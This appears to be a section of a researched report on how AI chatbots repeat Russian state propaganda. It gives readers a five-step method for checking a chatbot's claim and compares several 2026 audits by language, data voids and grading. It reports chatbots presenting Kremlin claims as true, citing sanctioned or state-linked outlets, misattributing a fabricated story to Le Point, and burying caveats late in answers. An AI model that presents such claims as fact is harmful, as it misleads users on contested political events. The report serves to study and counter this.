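Readers can search sanctions lists quickly, but the results are easy to misread. A match means that a government has publicly accused the organisation of something, and the entry usually explains what. Finding no match means very little, because following Kremlin narratives does not in itself put an outlet on a sanctions list. According to Propastop, the hostile source that chatbots cited most in the Latvian study was bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow those narratives.

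### Asking the chatbot again

Loaded questions raised the rate of bad answers both in ISD's audit and in the Estonian test that BNN reported, so it helps to ask whether something happened before asking why. Chatbots do sometimes correct a false premise. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot they tested corrected the question.

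False stories about Ukrainian corruption often include very specific names, such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus, an example Lawfare gives. Such names can create data voids, so a search for the hotel may find mainly pages that tell the false story, even when the reader's question is neutral. A broader question about what investigators have found about the Ukrainian president's property is more likely to reach independent reporting.

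Caulfield recommends asking for a "second whack", in which the user tells the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and summarise them. He says the second answer is usually better. This is an expert's experience, not a measured result, but it is plausible because the new instruction can prompt another search and directs the model's attention to the quality of the sources. But the chatbot may retrieve the same pages again. A new conversation is a slightly better test because the first answer is no longer part of the model's input. Another company's chatbot is better still because it may use a different search engine.

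The pages a chatbot draws on may be the problem. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers from Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources didn't necessarily cause the failures, since stories with few good sources are harder for any system to debunk.

It is more useful to ask a chatbot who first reported an event and who has independently confirmed it, and then to check the reply, than to ask for opposing evidence. If the event was invented, asking for opposing evidence invites false balance. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video that impersonated *Le Point*, and a search of the magazine's own site would have exposed the mistake.

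The statement that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end of its answer. Readers should therefore finish a chatbot's answer before repeating anything from it.

### Comparing languages and outlets

Someone who asked a question in Russian has good reason to ask it again in another language. In the Latvian study, 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 4 per cent of those in Latvian. A January 2026 study of six chatbots by Policy Genome, reported by Euronews (2026), also found that language affects how likely an answer is to contain propaganda. If the two answers disagree, the reader knows that something needs checking but not which answer is right. Asking the chatbot to search in the language of the country concerned can also help. Caulfield has seen a chatbot find the only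 existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

Unlike another chatbot answer, an article in an established outlet has a named publisher that can be held responsible and usually corrects its errors. Established outlets still make mistakes. The Independent's article, for example, described the foundation as run by Prigozhin, who had died the year before. Storm-1516 has also paid for articles in real newspapers, so a reader should look for two outlets that did their own reporting.

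If no outlet mentions the story, its age matters. A sensational accusation that is two hours old may be true but not yet confirmed. If no Ukrainian or foreign newsroom has confirmed any part of an accusation about a president's inner circle after six months, it is probably false.

### Do people check, and does it help?

Few people seem to open the links. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. People claim to click more often when surveyed. In a six-country Reuters Institute survey the same year, about a third of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources.

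Pew's figures cover search pages, where many people only want a quick fact, and chatbot users may behave differently. Still, the figures weaken Google's defence that a failed answer can provide useful links.

Checking can also backfire. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2023, Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked some participants to search online before judging recent news articles. Those who searched were about 19 per cent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, which was more likely when they pasted in the article's headline. Data voids can thus mislead human readers too, which is a strong reason to search in words other than those of the accusation.

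Training gives more encouraging results. Sam Wineburg and colleagues taught American high school students "lateral reading", which means leaving an unfamiliar site to find out what others say about it. In their 2022 study of 499 students, those who took six lessons became better at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. But six lessons are much more than a list of tips, and neither experiment used chatbot answers.

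### One claim, checked in five steps

Suppose a reader in Riga asks a chatbot why Ukrainian officials are mining cryptocurrency during power cuts, and the chatbot supports the story, cites a months-long investigation by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and links to the foundation's site. Mistral's model gave Demos a similar answer, which InternetUA also describes.

1. **Open the link.** The reader notes the publisher's name and the address, fondfbr.ru, and then looks for evidence that somebody else could examine, such as a document, a named witness or the location of a mine. The length of an investigation is not evidence. If the page doesn't open, the reader can go to the next step with the name alone.

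2. **Search for the publisher.** A search engine is better for this than the same chatbot. Searching for the foundation's name together with "founder" or "sanctions" should lead past its own pages to independent coverage, such as Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The reader learns that Prigozhin created the foundation, which is reason enough not to rely on it alone.

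3. **Search the sanctions lists.** The European Commission's consolidated list and the EU Sanctions Map are both free. Translations of Russian names vary, so the single word "injustice" is a safer search than the full name. The EU entry gives the same web address as the link, which rules out a confusion with some other group. The US Treasury's search tool will probably show no match. It also returns similar names if the user lowers the required match score, and one of them may be the Foundation for National Values Protection, a different body. The European entry shows that the Council of the EU accuses the foundation of manipulating information. It does not show that this particular story is false.

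4. **Search for the event instead of the accusation.** The reader types "causes of Ukraine electricity shortage" and leaves out cryptocurrency and Zelensky. The results should include reporting on Russian strikes and assessments by energy bodies. The International Energy Agency, for instance, reported in 2024 that Ukraine had lost about two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity. Destruction and occupation on that scale explain the power cuts without any secret mines.

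5. **Ask again in a new conversation.** A suitable question would be: "Is there evidence, from anyone other than the Foundation to Battle Injustice or sites that repeat its reports, that cryptocurrency mining caused Ukraine's power shortage?" If the chatbot offers a new source, the reader checks it in the same way. If it offers none, that agrees with the fourth step but adds only a little to it.

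The reader can reasonably conclude that the story has no independent support and that the shortage has a much better explanation. The five steps do not rule out the possibility that some Ukrainian official has mined cryptocurrency.

If the link leads to a copy, the sanctions lists will probably not help. The reader can look in the text for a credit or a link to the foundation, or search for an unusual sentence in quotation marks, which often finds the original of a reprint. Neither method works on an article that software has reworded and stripped of its source. The fourth step still works because it does not depend on knowing where the story began, so it is the best choice for a reader with time for only one step.

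## Tests of newer chatbots from October to December 2026

When reporters asked about the Demos results, OpenAI replied that the tested model had been retired, and Mistral said its model was a raw model, not a finished product. Three studies published between October and December 2026 found that newer chatbots still repeated Kremlin claims on subjects that hardly anyone else had written about, and still cited Russian state sources when people asked in Russian. They did both much less often on ordinary questions about Ukraine. None of the studies was about the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but its invented scandals are the kind of subject on which the chatbots did worst.

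### Questions with few good sources

On 12 October GDI published its test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, which it appears to have run in August. GDI wrote questions about data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites had filled. For each model, 128 answers dealt with contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of these answers and Mistral in 71 per cent.

"Repeated" includes answers that went on to question or reject the claim. Of its answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and presented it as true in 28 per cent. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 20 and 48 per cent. The table converts these figures into shares of all 128 answers.

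| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The nearly identical headline rates therefore hide a large difference. The Estonian test in June, which The Decoder described, had also ranked Claude models far above Mistral's.

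One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's statement that it had, but added that every report it could find came from Sputnik or TASS, the Russian state news agency, and that it had found no independent confirmation. This answer counts towards the 70 per cent, although a careful journalist might have written much the same.

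Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from a flat statement that Russia held the village to a statement that there was no evidence of this. Someone who asked only once could not have known that the answers varied so much.

GDI says that Russia did not take Volnoye and that this is why no mainstream outlet reported it. But newspapers don't cover every village in a war, so the lack of coverage proves little by itself. The category "contested or false" may include a few claims that later turn out to be true. The foundation's story about human flesh in meat supplies is a much clearer case of a false claim.

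The sample is also small. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from 16 questions, and a single question that a model always got wrong would add about six percentage points to its rate. The 70 per cent figure is a fair warning about data voids, but it is weak evidence of how the models handle other questions.

Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used. An audit that only counted links would have missed those sources. Claude read more high-risk Russian sites, such as RT or Sputnik, than Mistral did, but drew on fewer of them in its answers.

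GDI's standard for citing a sanctioned site is to name the source clearly, put the claim in context and debunk it where appropriate. Claude's answer about Volnoye meets most of this standard. Mistral's unqualified "yes" does not, although it named the Russian defence ministry as its source.

### A test of an exclusion list

GDI tested its proposal for a regularly updated exclusion list by trying a list of 191 sites on Claude. It compared 34 answers produced without the list to 34 matching answers produced with it. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and one of the answers with it.

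The list did not measurably change what Claude concluded. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. A sample this small could also have missed a useful improvement, so exclusion lists may still change some answers. But the result shows that a chatbot can accept some propaganda sites' claims even after a company removes nearly all the known sites from its search results.

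Copies on unlisted sites, the model's training or the premise of the question could each explain this. Checking the remaining search results would help to distinguish between them.

GDI calls exclusion lists a partial solution, which fits its own results. GDI has licensed such a list to advertising companies, so it has a stake in the idea, but it still published an unfavorable result.

### Latvia's election in three languages

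In November, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published the much larger Riga study of Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October. They tested Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews over ten weeks before and after the vote. They asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English and collected 18,263 answers, or about 28 per question for each assistant and language.

The researchers in this study recorded whether each answer cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, whereas GDI had measured claims. Propastop, an Estonian site that monitors propaganda, also gives the rates for sources that such states own outright.

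| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Owned only |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Answers in Russian used hostile sources more often than answers in Latvian on 52 of the 54 questions.

In Russian, Gemini cited such sources in 57.5 per cent of its answers, Claude in 41.4 per cent, Google's AI Overviews in 20 per cent and OpenAI's search tool in 16.8 per cent. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews but evidently selects sources differently in each, so the results probably do not merely reflect what is on the web in Russian.

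Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped using Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. Propastop suggests that Anthropic may have changed its search or filtering system. If so, the company showed that it could act within weeks, though against outlets whose content the EU had already banned.

Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the share was as high as 80 per cent. A year earlier, ChatGPT had listed one of the foundation's articles when Re:Baltica asked a similar question.

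A data void can't explain this, because there is plenty of reliable material on Latvia's treatment of Russian speakers. Claude used Russia's Central Election Commission as a source on how Latvians vote, although Latvian official sites carry the same information. A search tool that looks for pages in the language of the question and doesn't weigh who published them would behave this way.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in hostile sources before the vote, and the covert Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of hostile citations. They concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. The lack of an increase is good evidence against a last-minute campaign but weaker evidence against a slow one, because material that Russian institutions have published steadily for years would also produce no increase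 before the vote.

The researchers compared their results with 13,476 answers about Sweden's election, in five languages. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9 per cent of the answers in Russian and 0.1 per cent of those in Swedish. The rates for Arabic and Somali were also below 1 per cent, so the problem does not affect minority languages in general.

The study shows that two neighbours in Riga who ask the assistants the same question in different languages may receive answers based on quite different sources. The assistants mostly got checkable facts right, and the study does not show that their answers changed anyone's vote.

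### Six thousand questions about Ukraine

The most reassuring results come from Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes software that samples documented Kremlin propaganda and news items, writes questions from both, and grades the answers.

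The software put 6,000 questions to five leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. It then checked whether each answer made arguments that match a known propaganda narrative, gave the Kremlin's view of events without correcting it, or cited a known propaganda outlet.

Fewer than 10 per cent of answers agreed with the narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda. The share was lower for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

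No model did best on every measure. According to Greene and Shapiro, Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. A company can therefore quote the measure on which its own model did best.

Greene and Shapiro's main criticism of earlier audits is that they were too small, which is only partly convincing. A small sample makes a result imprecise, but the error can go in either direction, so size alone cannot explain why so many small audits found high rates. The choice of questions explains this better. Greene and Shapiro also criticise earlier researchers for using opaque procedures to write their questions, and this objection seems stronger.

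If the automated grading software misjudges a certain type of answer, it will repeat the mistake thousands of times, and a larger sample will not reveal the error. The paper also went through at least one revision before publication, so the models it tested may be older than those in the other two studies.

The gap between this study and the Demos report is smaller than it looks. Demos's 16.6 per cent includes answers that only treated a claim as a legitimate part of the debate. Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10 per cent covers only answers that agreed with a narrative. They have a separate measure for answers that gave Kremlin views without correction, which is close to Demos's broader category.

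### Why the rates disagree

The choice of questions explains much of the difference between 70 per cent and less than 10 per cent. GDI looked for claims that few reliable outlets had covered. The Princeton software drew on documented propaganda narratives, many of which journalists and fact-checkers have written about at length.

Chatbots seem to have less trouble with a false story that is new than with one that only its inventors have written about. In the July test by NPR and NewsGuard, the false stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. The chatbots still debunked most of them. But NewsGuard had fact-checks for these stories, so somebody had already investigated them.

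Riddle, an online journal about Russia, had drawn a similar conclusion from the audits of 2025.

The language of the question also matters, though perhaps only for certain languages. In its 2025 audit, ISD found Russian sources in 12 of 60 answers for Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 for French and German. The difference is small, but the audit included no questions in Russian. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* included some in September 2026. It found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results saved with 14 of 98 answers in Russian and with none of the 98 matching answers in English. These results do not prove that a model used the pages.

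State media are easy for AI systems to find because they are usually free, publish a great deal and appear in many languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study based on 118 million state media articles, found that retrieval can make answers in different languages diverge further, especially when the system searches state media written for foreign audiences. The study did not test the foundation's English, French and German articles, which are also written for foreign audiences.

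A chatbot's answers can differ between languages even without web search. Policy Genome asked Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, without web access, why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds, the model correctly confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. On two questions about American elections, none of the seven models tested showed a confirmed difference between languages.

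Greene and Shapiro mention no questions in Russian in their account of the Ukraine study. In a separate project on the 2026 US election, they found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. The low rates in the Ukraine study may therefore not apply to Russian speakers in Riga.

A broader definition of a bad source also raises the rate. In the Latvian study, the rate of 34.6 per cent for Russian would fall by almost half if only state-owned sources counted. Other researchers might have left out bb.lv, the Latvian site that the assistants cited most. A March memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) reported "state-aligned" media, from any country, in 57 per cent of responses. Its definition included Qatar's Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu agency, which many editors would not put in the same category as RT.

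Gemini cited no Kremlin domains in the Princeton study but had the highest rate of hostile sources in the Latvian one. Differences in definitions and language together probably explain the disagreement. bb.lv is not a Kremlin domain, and a filter that removes RT and Sputnik would not remove it. The two studies may also have tested different versions of Gemini.

How answers are graded can change a rate just as much. Claude's failure rate in the GDI test is 70 per cent if every repetition of a claim counts as a failure, 28 per cent if only answers that fail to question the claim count, and 20 per cent if only answers that present it as true count. Mistral's rates on the same three definitions are 71, 57 and 34 per cent.

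Even on the narrowest grading, the rates on data voids are far above 10 per cent, so grading does not fully explain the differences between studies. Claude "almost always" corrected Kremlin views in the Princeton study but questioned only 60 per cent of the claims it repeated in the GDI study. A model can correct a claim more easily when the search also returns a page that contradicts it.

### Rare questions and everyday use

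A high rate on rare questions is compatible with a low rate overall. If *s* is the share of questions that fall into a data void, *h* is the failure rate on those questions and *l* is the rate on all others, the overall rate is

*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *l*.

Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about Ukraine in a month, and 100 of them concern a story that only propaganda sites have covered. Suppose also that the chatbot repeats the story in 70 per cent of those cases, as in the GDI test, and repeats propaganda in 1 per cent of its answers to the other 99,900 questions. The numbers of questions and the 1 per cent rate are invented.

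The 100 rare questions produce 70 bad answers and the rest produce 999, for a total of 1,069, or about 1.1 per cent of all answers. A researcher who tests only the rare questions will correctly report a rate of 70 per cent for those questions, while one who samples all of them will correctly report about 1.1 per cent overall.

The average is low, so most users would rarely see a bad answer, but someone who asks about the invented story still has a 70 per cent risk of getting one. Fixing the data voids completely would barely change the average, because 999 of the 1,069 bad answers come from other questions.

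But the share of rare questions can rise suddenly. If a fake video spreads widely and 5,000 of the 100,000 questions are about it, the chatbot gives 3,500 bad answers about the video and 950 about everything else. The overall rate of bad answers rises to about 4.5 per cent, four times as high as before, even though nobody has changed the model or its search tool. Storm-1516's videos and paid articles could have this effect.

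An average failure rate from a quiet month would poorly reflect the risk in a week like the one in October when the fake Talarico video described by the Council on Foreign Relations appeared. The rate should fall again once reporters and fact-checkers have written about the video, but some people will have voted by then.

Outside researchers can estimate *h* and *l* with audits, but they cannot measure *s*, because they don't know what people ask. The AI companies have that information in their logs.
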